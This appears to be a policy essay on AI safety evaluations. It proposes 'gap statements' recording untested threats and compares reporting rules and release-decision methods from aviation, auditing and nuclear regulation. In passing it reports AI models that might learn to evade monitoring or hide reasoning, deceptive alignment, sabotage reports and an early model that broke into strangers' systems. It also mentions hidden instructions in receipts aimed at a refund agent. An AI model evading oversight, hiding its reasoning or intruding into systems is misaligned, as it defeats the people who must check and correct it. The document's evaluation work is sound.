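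METR relied more heavily on information from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no robust time horizon for the model, so it judged the model's abilities from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR was also somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because a company that catches and reports cheating would probably catch worse behaviour. METR may become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to evade the monitoring. It considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

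### Open hazards on the Nimrod

Writing a doubt down achieves little if people approve the system without reading the record. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel most likely started the fire when it touched a hot-air duct.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's independent inquiry, described the history of the Nimrod's safety case in the Nimrod Review (2009). BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the fire hazard at the duct. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported approval without properly checking the work.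 When the Ministry of Defence's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards, it wrongly classed the duct fire as tolerable.

Under Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. That rule would have helped only if somebody had enforced it, and everyone involved had a reason not to look closely. Many of them assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they used that clean record to excuse gaps in the analysis that was supposed to test that assumption.

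### Do AI safety cases deserve the name?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice. The researchers object mainly to the timing. In aviation, engineers build the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. Decisions made throughout development make the aircraft safe, and test flights only confirm this. AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. They can't justify this by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries, because those industries built theirs differently.

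They also lack the records that normally support a safety case. A hazard log lists each hazard and what people have done about it, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. These records would probably have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when staff had discussed sycophancy but no test covered it, because an open entry with a named owner is harder to overlook than a discussion.

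British regulators expect risk owners to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest the same principle for AI, but note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. If so, no cost would be disproportionate, and the risk owner could never accept even a tiny probability of catastrophe. Risk owners can apply the principle to such cases only if the harm has a finite value or its probability is low enough to ignore.

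A defender of AI safety cases could reply that aircraft engineers know what their design decisions do, while AI developers often learn what a training decision does only by testing the result. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, to struggle with large neural networks, and they acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

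The reply explains why AI developers rely so much on tests, but it doesn't excuse them from recording how they trained the model. METR needed to know whether OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide its reasoning, because otherwise harmless-looking reasoning would be weak evidence. Testing the finished model could not have settled that question.

The Nimrod aircraft is a better example for the defender. It had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a customer with long experience of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues would call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people already believe, and they warn that AI safety cases could go the same way. Established practice evidently does not always prevent paper safety.

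Established notation does not supply a complete list of threats. One worked example has the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and supports it by examining two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example is only an illustration, but a reviewer could record, as a defeater to its first step, that there may be a third hazard.

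## What a written record of gaps should contain

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and many evaluations don't have one, so whoever approves a release needs a short written account of what the tests would have missed. This account, called a gap statement, lists each gap in the evaluation's coverage, the reason for it, and its effect on the conclusion.

The record should be short because some readers may only skim it. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts who design, write or support evaluations. Some said that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Such readers will probably miss a gap that appears only in an appendix.

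### Eight fields

| Field | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The exact model, instructions and tools, and which safeguards were on | Readers apply the result to a product that nobody tested |
| Threats examined | Who or what could cause each harm, by what route, and how the team drew up the list | "Biological risk: low" might cover novices, experts or both |
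| Threats excluded | Each threat the team left out, and why | Readers take silence for reassurance |
| Adversary profile | Goal, knowledge, access, resources and number of attempts | Readers assume the result covers a stronger attacker than it does |
| Detection probability | A number or range for each threat, and its basis | A weak test looks like a strong one |
| Access and time | What the evaluators could see and change, and for how long | A rushed search looks like a thorough one |
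| Effect on the conclusion | What would be false if the threat were present | Readers get a list of caveats and no way to rank them |
| Expiry | Events that would make the statement wrong, and a latest date | People rely on an old result for a changed system |

The first field has to mention safeguards because developers sometimes report only results from tests with safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak.

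Detection probability is the hardest field to fill in, and the basis for the estimate matters more than the number. "80 percent, from 50 planted examples" deserves much more trust than "80 percent, in our judgment". A team with no estimate should write "unknown", because readers may take an empty cell to mean there was nothing to report.

The effect field states which conclusion would be wrong if the gap hides a problem, so that readers can act on the caveat. If the record contains only "We did not test long conversations," readers have to guess whether this matters. Adding "If the model gives worse advice in long conversations, our conclusion about teenage users is wrong" lets a company that sells to teenagers see what to test next.

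### A gap statement for the refund agent

The evaluators of the online shop's refund agent might write the following page. All the figures are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Customers who write in English and use one account each are unlikely to obtain more than £10,000 a year in refunds we do not owe. |
| System tested | Agent version 2.3 with its March instructions, the live refund tool and a copy of the order database. A human must approve any refund above £100, and any refund that rests on an attachment once these reach £150 in a week. |
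| Threats examined | Undeserved refunds, strangers who claim someone else's refund, double payments, hidden instructions in receipts. We drew up the list from a fault tree and last year's complaints. |
| Threats excluded | Dishonest employees (our auditors will examine this in June). Unsafe product advice (nobody on the team could judge it). |
| Adversary | A customer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and up to 20 attempts. |
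| Access and time | Two testers for ten working days. They could read the agent's instructions and logs, but could not inspect or retrain the underlying model. |
| Out of date when | The supplier changes the model; we add a language or a tool, or raise a limit; refunds rise by half in any week; or on 1 October at the latest. |

| Gap | Chance that our tests would have caught it | Effect on the conclusion |
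|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in ordinary chats | About 82%. We planted 50 fake cases among 1,000 real trial chats, and reviewers found 41. They found no real ones. | Allows for a loss of £1,460 a year. |
| Hidden text in receipts | High for tricks like the 300 we tried, unknown for others. | Allows for £7,800 a year, the most that the weekly limit lets through. |
| Refund tool pays twice after a time-out | Perhaps 30%. This is a guess, since we planted no faults. | Holds if this happens no more than seven times a year. |
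| One person with many accounts | Almost none. No test compares accounts. | Outside the conclusion, but 112 refunds of £90 would cost more than £10,000. |
| Chats in Swahili | Low. We tried 20 requests, all machine-translated. | Outside the conclusion. Do not offer Swahili on the strength of this evaluation. |
| Dishonest employees, unsafe product advice | None. | Outside the conclusion. Get both assessments before calling the agent safe. |

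A reader can check the £10,000 figure from this page. The reviewers would have noticed only about 82 percent of wrong payments, so reading 1,000 chats gave about as much evidence as a perfect reading of 820. By the rule of three, up to 0.37 percent of chats (3 ÷ 820) could end in a wrong payment. If the shop expects 4,000 refund chats a year and loses at most £100 on each wrong payment, it could lose about £1,460 a year. Adding £7,800 for receipts brings the total to £9,260. The remaining £740 would cover seven double payments of £100.

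The 82 percent is uncertain, because 41 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 69 percent. At that rate, the loss from ordinary chats could be £1,740, leaving room for only four double payments. Whoever approves the agent might reasonably ask for a better test of time-outs first.

Suppose the team's first draft of the conclusion left out "and use one account each". When somebody filled in the effect of the fourth gap, the team saw that the conclusion was unsupported and narrowed it by adding those words. The manager can now see that nobody has put a limit on the shop's total losses, which the first draft would have hidden.

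The page can list only gaps the team knows about, so it also records how the team drew up its list of threats, in this case from a fault tree and last year's complaints. A reviewer who has seen a different kind of fraud can then work out whether those sources would have included it.

### Rules for reporting results, and rules for reporting gaps

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Staufer and colleagues propose "audit cards", which record who evaluated a system, what they tested and how, with what access and on what terms, and who reviewed the work.

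MLCommons, an industry non-profit, runs AILuminate, which grades chatbots on 12 kinds of hazardous answer. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains what the grades mean.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law, and *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text enacted in September 2025.

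| | Limits of the tests that developers ran | Threats that no test covered |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM (voluntary) | Yes: major limits on how well each test reflects the threat | No |
| Audit cards (voluntary) | Yes: limitations, assumptions, access and resources | Indirectly, through scope and limitations |
| AILuminate (a benchmark's account of itself) | Yes: artificial prompts, variable results | Some, by name |
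| EU Code (voluntary, tied to a law) | Yes: assumptions, uncertainties, access and resources | No list, but developers must state what would undo their reasoning |
| SB 53 (law) | No: summaries of assessments and their results | No |

Under STREAM, a developer has to name the threat model behind each test, including the type of attacker. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will help outsiders notice important gaps in the risks tested, but the developer doesn't have to report those gaps itself. It could meet every criterion for one excellent biology benchmark without mentioning that it had run no chemistry tests. The criteria also cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can comply if it gives enough detail for readers to find the flaws.

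STREAM's sample text shows how a developer can report a gap alongside a result. An imaginary developer decides before testing that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The developer then admits that about 30 percent of the questions concern techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use. Readers can then see why to discount the score and roughly by how much.

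MLCommons warns that "performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe" because the tests have only "negative predictive power". Taken literally, this means that only a bad grade is informative, which is too pessimistic about faults that the benchmark would usually catch.

*AILuminate* (2025) explains that the benchmark sends one prompt and grades one response, so it doesn't cover hazards that emerge over a long dialogue or the cumulative effects of repeated use. A company that sells a companion chatbot can tell from this that the benchmark misses much of what the company needs to know. The web page for version 1.0 still carries a warning that version 0.5 lacks several important hazards, but doesn't name them. A reader can't tell whether the warning still applies, a problem that the version and expiry fields address.

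MLCommons' work also produced a running record of gaps. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that the people who built version 0.5 noticed problems that would give users a false sense of safety, and listed them along with any fixes. The list grew during work on version 1.0, and it includes failures that nobody had fixed or knew how to fix.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a gap statement. A developer that signs it must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and describe the access and resources it gave evaluators. The developer has to update its report if one of the listed conditions occurs, the model gets new tools, or there is a serious incident. These duties match the fields for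 effect, access and expiry fairly well.

The Code doesn't require developers to list the threats they considered but left untested, although signatories can't skip the risks that the Code itself specifies. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where the Code requires one.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A developer can comply without stating what it did not assess. However, it must also list the languages the model supports. If the summary names the languages used in testing, a reader could compare the two lists to see which supported languages were not tested.

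The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might cover a developer that publishes a clean result while hiding a gap it knows would overturn that result. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that never looked for the gap would probably have an easier defence than one that found and hid it.

### What developers disclose

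Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine components. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation, so a report could get full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

| What the report disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
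|---|---|
| Limitations, at least briefly | 18 |
| Limitations, comprehensively | 8 |
| Assumptions, at least briefly | 12 |
| Assumptions, comprehensively | 0 |
| The evaluators' access or resources | 7 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, paid or kept free of conflicts | 3 |
| Events that would make the results out of date | 0 |

Most reports therefore contained some caveats, but few contained the facts a reader would need to judge how much those caveats matter. The scoring is coarse, and some of the reports are now three years old. Practice has since improved in places. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report lists changes to its models that the report's reasoning would not cover.

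Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international statements and company policies. Only two called for the report to describe evaluators' access and resources. One of the two was a draft of the EU Code, and the final version kept the requirement.

A company's safety framework shows what the company has promised to look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It included a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

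The median score was 16 percent for risk identification, which covers classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how each could lead to harm. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 47 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a gap statement, such a company could describe weak tests within those categories but would probably have little to report about threats outside them.

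The percentages depend on the criteria and weights that Stelling and colleagues chose, and on their use of industries that have had decades to develop their methods as the benchmark. They also scored written commitments, and a company may search for unknown risks without promising to, or promise to search and then not do it.

### Who can leave, and who can cut

What evaluators can put in the record depends partly on their agreement with the developer. In METR's pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies, any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

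Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies join such an exercise and 20 have a serious problem. The assessors find it at 16 of them, and all 16 leave. The published report then covers the other 84 companies and lists no serious problems, so readers will think such problems are rare, even though one in five of the companies that joined has one. The right to leave doesn't weaken the evidence about any company that stays, because four of the 84 companies with clean results have a problem the assessors missed, whether or not companies are allowed to leave.

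METR's pilot reached some uncomfortable conclusions about the four companies that stayed, so criticism evidently did not drive every company away, but readers can't tell whether any others took part. MLCommons handles refusals more openly. Its results page names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results. Readers can see which systems are missing, though not how safe they are.

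The four companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

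These choices probably did little harm to METR's overall conclusion, because METR kept the right to publish it without the companies' approval. But a customer who wants to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring may need the details that METR considered irrelevant. A statement about redactions therefore has to specify which conclusion it refers to.

Anthropic could veto or redact METR's October 2026 review of its misalignment argument. It did neither, but readers can't infer that these powers had no influence on what the reviewers wrote. METR says the need for good working relationships affected its judgment even in the pilot, where no company could block the public report.

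A reviewer can have a close relationship with a developer and still criticize its work. For example, METR used non-public material from Anthropic in its critical *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Evaluators can avoid such terms by testing without the company's help, but they then see less. METR labels each of its published model evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Twelve of the 15 are partnerships. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public, so METR could get a copy without permission.

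Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement gives a METR team employee-like access, which should make the team more likely than outside evaluators to learn of a contractors' platform or an unmonitored system. The team's gap statement would still need to name any systems the team could not enter and anyone who could cut or delay what it wrote.

The EU Code limits how long a developer can delay publication of findings by some outside evaluators who test a model after release. If these evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure and meet certain other conditions, the developer can't take legal or technical action against them for publishing. It can normally delay their findings for at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk.

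### Whether a list of gaps helps attackers

Anyone who reads "No test compares accounts" in the shop's gap statement learns a promising way to steal from it. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that its filters against biological weapons did not cover contractors, someone who wanted help with a pathogen would have known to apply for contract work there.

How much an attacker gains from learning about a gap depends on how hard the gap is to find. An attacker can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot answers harmful requests in Swahili, so disclosing that nobody tested Swahili saves only those few minutes. An outsider would have had much more trouble finding out how a contractors' platform was configured. An attacker who tries an untested route may also find that it is protected.

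A published gap statement could also help a model with harmful aims, because the statement may end up in a later model's training data, where the model could learn which of its actions nobody checks. Anthropic's models failed to guess some monitoring weaknesses that a public list would have revealed.

Secrecy can also do harm. Nobody had published the contractors' gap, and it lasted eleven months. A misuser could have found it by accident just by getting the job, while the people who might have closed it did not know it was there. That is a strong reason to write gaps down and show them to at least some people.

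Redaction is one way to limit the danger. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample test question with the pathogen, the gene and most of the answer blacked out. A reader can still see that the question requires a step-by-step laboratory protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe the redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to state whether the missing text would change the reader's conclusion.

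Someone who has seen the full text of a report can check what the public version leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions. Anthropic shared its unredacted report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version.

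METR's published report on its pilot opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much more useful than an unexplained redaction, but it can cover only what the companies showed METR. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

Developers can publish some gaps in full once they have closed them, as Anthropic did with the contractors' platforms. Other gaps have no foreseeable fix, such as Anthropic's inability to stop a state programme from stealing its models. Publishing that gap probably tells a capable government little it didn't already suspect, but a customer or regulator may not have thought of it.

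Most fields in a gap statement, such as the version tested, the time allowed and the expiry date, are of little use to an attacker. The danger is mainly in describing the route an attacker could take, and a developer can often leave that out while still publishing its effect. The shop's public version might read: "We did not test one way customers could obtain refunds dishonestly. If they use it, we could lose more than £10,000 a year. Our auditors have the details and agree with this estimate."

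## How to decide when an evaluation leaves threats out

A gap statement lists the threats that nobody tested. Whoever decides on a release still has to approve or refuse it, and the size of those untested threats often matters more to the decision than anything the evaluators measured.

### Adding up the risk

total risk ≈ risk left from the threats that evaluators tested + risk from the threats they left out

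Suppose that, after testing, the covered threats carry a 0.5 percent chance of serious harm, and outside experts estimate a 3 percent chance from the one excluded threat. The total is about 3.5 percent. The developer can do one more round of work before release, on either the covered threats or the excluded one.

| What the developer does | Covered threats | Excluded threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
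| Nothing more | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Halves the covered risk | 0.25% | 3% | 3.25% |
| Tests the excluded threat and gets a clean result | 0.5% | 0.65% | about 1.2% |

The last row applies Bayes' rule to a test with an 80 percent detection probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Even this mediocre test of the neglected threat does nine times as much good as halving the risk from the other threats. A developer may still prefer to improve the tests it already has, because its staff know how to do that.

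The test might not come back clean, though. There is about a 7 percent chance of an alarm, and after an alarm the chance that the threat is real rises from 3 to 33 percent. If the developer would release the model anyway, the average risk stays at 3 percent and the test has achieved nothing. Let a be the chance that the developer withholds or fixes the model after a correct alarm. Averaged over all the models it might test, the risk that remains from the excluded threat is

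3% × (1 − 0.8a)

which is 0.6 percent if the developer always acts, and 1.8 percent if it acts half the time.

Adding the probabilities gives every harm equal weight. If some harms are worse than others, the approver has to multiply each probability by the size of its harm before adding. The sum also depends on the excluded threat passing the separability test, so that leaving it out does not distort the 0.5 percent.

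### When nobody can defend a number

Often no expert will estimate the probability of an excluded threat. An approver who then considers only the covered threats is in effect assigning it a probability of zero. Assigning 50 percent because nobody knows is no better, since anyone could then raise the total risk by splitting one threat into two.

It usually helps to work backwards from the total risk the approver will accept. If that is 2 percent and the covered threats account for 0.5 percent, the threats left out can add at most 1.5 percent. The approver can then ask whether anyone can defend 1.5 percent as an upper limit. This is easier to answer than a request for a best estimate, and experts who refused to give an estimate will sometimes answer it.

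If one expert estimates 0.1 percent and another estimates 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent, which neither believes. The approver learns from the disagreement that the decision depends on which expert is right, which is a good reason to run a test.

Another approach is to limit the harm without knowing how likely it is, as the online shop did with its weekly limit on refunds that rely on an attachment. This works for money, but harm from a pathogen is much harder to cap.

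All of this applies only to threats that somebody has named. Some of these are factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for including in their analysis. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, described such factors in a 2007 draft of its guidance on uncertainty. An approver can at least demand an upper limit for them.

### Five options

| Option | Reasonable when | Likely to fail when |
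|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, and nobody can defend an upper limit | Users would turn to something riskier |
| Approve only within the tested conditions | The developer can enforce the conditions | The conditions exist only in the terms of use |
| Add safeguards aimed at the gap | One barrier would stop the threat however it arises | Nobody checks that the barrier is in place |
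| Commission another evaluation | The result could change the decision, and waiting is affordable | The new team has the same blind spot |
| Approve with monitoring and a trigger for review | Harm would start small, and people would notice it and could undo it | The first incident could be the catastrophe |

When the model is an agent, an evaluation covers fewer conditions than it appears to. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends on its scaffolding as well as on the model, and wants evaluation reports to specify which claim the setup was designed to test. An approval that names only the model is therefore far too broad. A shop that uses the model for customer chats could enforce an "English only" condition by having its software pass chats in other languages to a person, but it could not enforce "honest customers only".

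Restricting how a model is used can't close every gap in its evaluation. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with five tasks and ten business days of access, to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR states in its summary that it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, or to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. No restriction on customers would fill the alignment gap, so the approver needs evidence about alignment from another source.

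A second evaluation should differ from the first in whatever caused the gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Ten more outside teams testing the finished model would have missed it too. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants evaluators to have the same access as employees and has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but the point about timing is correct.

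Independence also matters, because an approver who commissions a second opinion may just get the first one again if the developer can edit the second team's report. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish where they disagree. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that their payment not depend on what they find.

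Approving a system with monitoring makes the public or its customers part of the test. If monitoring catches each incident independently with probability d, an average of 1/d incidents will have happened by the time it catches one, which is two if d is one half and ten if d is one tenth. That is acceptable when the incidents are rude replies.

Monitoring also produces evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR based its confidence partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. But an incident can trigger a review only if someone notices it, and Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of the same model had broken into strangers' systems in January. A condition such as "we will review the approval after any serious incident" is of little use without an estimate of what share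 of serious incidents the company would notice.

### The case for stopping

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development unless the developer can justify what its tests assume. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A failed capability test supports a claim of safety only if the threat list is complete, the proxy tasks are valid and the evaluators brought out the model's abilities.
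2. If the developer can't justify those assumptions, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.
3. The developer of a high-risk system needs a good case for safety before it continues.
4. So development should stop unless outside experts judge that the assumptions very probably hold.

The rule covers development as well as release because training a misaligned model and using it internally could lead to a loss of control before the model is released, as Barnett and Thiergart argue in their later paper. They still recommend that developers run the tests.

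The second step is too strong. An unjustified assumption makes the detection probability uncertain, but that doesn't mean the probability is no higher than the false-alarm rate. A clean result from a test that catches half of all dangerous models still lowers a 10 percent risk to 5.5 percent. Barnett and Thiergart could accept this and keep their conclusion, since 5.5 percent is far too high a risk of catastrophe. Their conclusion depends mainly on the third step, which places the burden of proof on the developer.

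A more serious difficulty is deciding which systems are "high-risk". No developer has a provably complete list of threats for any system, even a small model that drafts restaurant menus, and nobody wants to halt work on that. The regulator therefore has to sort systems into high-risk and low-risk before applying the rule. If it sorts them by capability tests, it relies on the assumptions that the rule treats as unjustified.

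The regulator could sort models by a cruder measure, such as the computing power used in training. This would cover some harmless models and miss some capable ones that took little compute to train, but nobody would have to trust an evaluation that found no danger. In practice, though, the rule would probably stop every frontier developer within the regulator's reach today, including careful ones, and none outside it.

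### Weighing the gap against the stakes

A more common view is that approvers should ask for evidence in proportion to the danger. This assumes that some gaps are likelier to lead to harm, or to worse harm, than others, that refusing or delaying approval also has downsides, and that approvers can estimate all of these well enough to compare them.

The decision to ignore a threat should depend on how much harm it could do as well as how likely it is. A shop might reasonably ignore a 3 percent chance of losing £10,000, which costs it £300 on average. A 3 percent chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people amounts to 3,000 deaths on average and should not be ignored.

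*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", each giving more confidence in an audit's findings than the one below. An approver such as a regulator could accept a low level for a product that recommends films and demand the highest for a model that writes its developer's security code. The approver would still have to work out the stakes, because the levels only rank how much an audit can support.

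The problem is the third premise. Estimates are least reliable where there is the least evidence, and the people who supply them usually want the release to go ahead. A developer that has used 0.5 percentage points of its 2 percent risk limit can write 1.4 beside the excluded threat, and nobody can show that this is wrong. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. There may be good reasons for both updates, but a company has a lot of freedom when it sets its own limit, estimates its own risk and then compares the two.

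Two precautions would remove much of it. The approver can set the acceptable total before seeing any results, and someone with no stake in the release can set the upper limit for each excluded threat. If that person can't defend a limit, the approver should treat that as a finding and not let the developer supply a limit instead.

### Comparing with the risk that already exists

Others think a release should be judged only by the risk it adds, not by the absolute size of the gap. They reason that because similar models are already available, a new one adds little risk, whether or not anyone has tested it for the excluded threat. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework partly accommodates this view. It lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would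 not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Leaving out a threat because other models already pose it works best for misuse. Someone who can already get help with a pathogen from a free model gains little from a second model that is equally good. The same reasoning works badly for a model that acts on its own, because a second such model adds to the risk from the first. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of starting a rogue deployment, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 percent.

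A claim that two models are similar also has to cover the ability the evaluation leaves out. A new model may have the same scores in mathematics and coding as an existing one but be much better at manipulating people. If nobody has tested either model for manipulation, nobody can say that the new one adds no risk.

Even if every comparison is accurate, developers could still raise the risk without limit. If each release may add up to 10 percent to the existing risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, the risk after 20 releases could be 6.7 times the original (1.1^20), even though each approval would have looked reasonable. A comparison therefore also needs a ceiling on total risk, and setting that ceiling brings back the question of absolute risk.

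Weighing, with the two precautions, seems the best of these approaches. It gives the same answer as Barnett and Thiergart when the harm would be catastrophic and nobody can defend an upper limit, and it allows the menu model.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Auditors have had to decide for a long time what to do when they can't see everything. Their rules are in an international standard, ISA 705, of which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) is the newest Irish version. An auditor who can't give a company's accounts a clean opinion has to choose from this grid:

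| | The problem is material but confined | The problem is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion because evidence is missing approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of a stated matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and must write that the firm "was engaged to audit" the accounts, because saying it had audited them would be misleading.

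The choice between the two depends on the word "pervasive". IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the text that South Africa's regulator publishes, defines it in the same terms as the Irish one. Effects are pervasive if they are not confined to particular items in the accounts, or if they are confined but could represent a substantial proportion of the whole. (There is a third test, for disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.)

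In the opening example, the excluded threat makes up 3 of the 3.5 percent, or 86 percent of the total risk. That is a substantial proportion, so an evaluator who followed the auditors' rule could not write "safe, except that we did not examine X" and would have to say that the evidence doesn't support a verdict. If the excluded threat were 0.05 percent, a qualified verdict would be fine.

Several of the finer rules would suit AI evaluation too:

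- If management restricts the audit, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction. If it refuses, the auditor must normally tell the people who oversee management, and look for another way to get the evidence.
- If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.
- In rare cases an auditor must disclaim an opinion even with enough evidence on each uncertainty, because the uncertainties might interact. Two AI reports that separately exclude thieves and self-copying models have this problem.
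- An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the whole may not give a clean opinion on one part in the same report.

The last rule may be too strict for AI. A customer who only wants to know about biological weapons could use a clean finding about them, even from an evaluator who can't judge the model overall. But the auditors have a point about prominence, since readers tend to remember the reassuring part.

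By these standards, some published reviews of AI risk would count as disclaimers of opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and an auditor who had seen only what management said about the company could not give an opinion on its financial statements. The reviewers state this limit at the top of their review, as an auditor would. Readers who quote the conclusion without the limit are treating the review as an audit of Anthropic, when it only assesses the argument in Anthropic's report.

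Limits on scope have weaker consequences in AI evaluation than in auditing. US securities regulators generally don't accept a company's accounts if the auditor qualified its opinion because the audit's scope was limited, so the company has a strong reason to lift the restriction. No comparable body rejects an AI model because its evaluators couldn't examine enough.

### What nuclear regulators do after finding an omission

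Nuclear regulators allow an analysis to leave risks out, but they prescribe what happens next. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the current version of the NRC's guidance, set out an order of work for a plant operator who wants permission to change something:

1. Establish what the decision requires the risk analysis to cover.
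2. Find what the existing analysis lacks.
3. Screen each missing item, first by argument and then with numbers, to see whether it could matter.
4. Deal with the items that could.
5. If a problem remains, narrow the request, refine the analysis, or add compensating measures or monitoring.

The fifth step contains four of the five options in the table above, and the regulator keeps the remaining option, refusal. The first step may be more useful to copy. An operator begins with the decision and so notices when something it needs is missing, whereas AI evaluators often begin with the tests they have and ask afterwards what those tests leave out.

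The NRC also compares the result with numerical thresholds in a separate document, Regulatory Guide 1.174. It normally won't consider a change that adds more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. If a change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator has to show that the plant's total yearly risk is below one in 10,000. Smaller increases are acceptable without a full calculation of the total, unless there are signs that it is already high. The guide combines a comparison with existing risk and a ceiling. Under the guide, staff also track how approved changes add up, which deals with the problem of the 20 releases.

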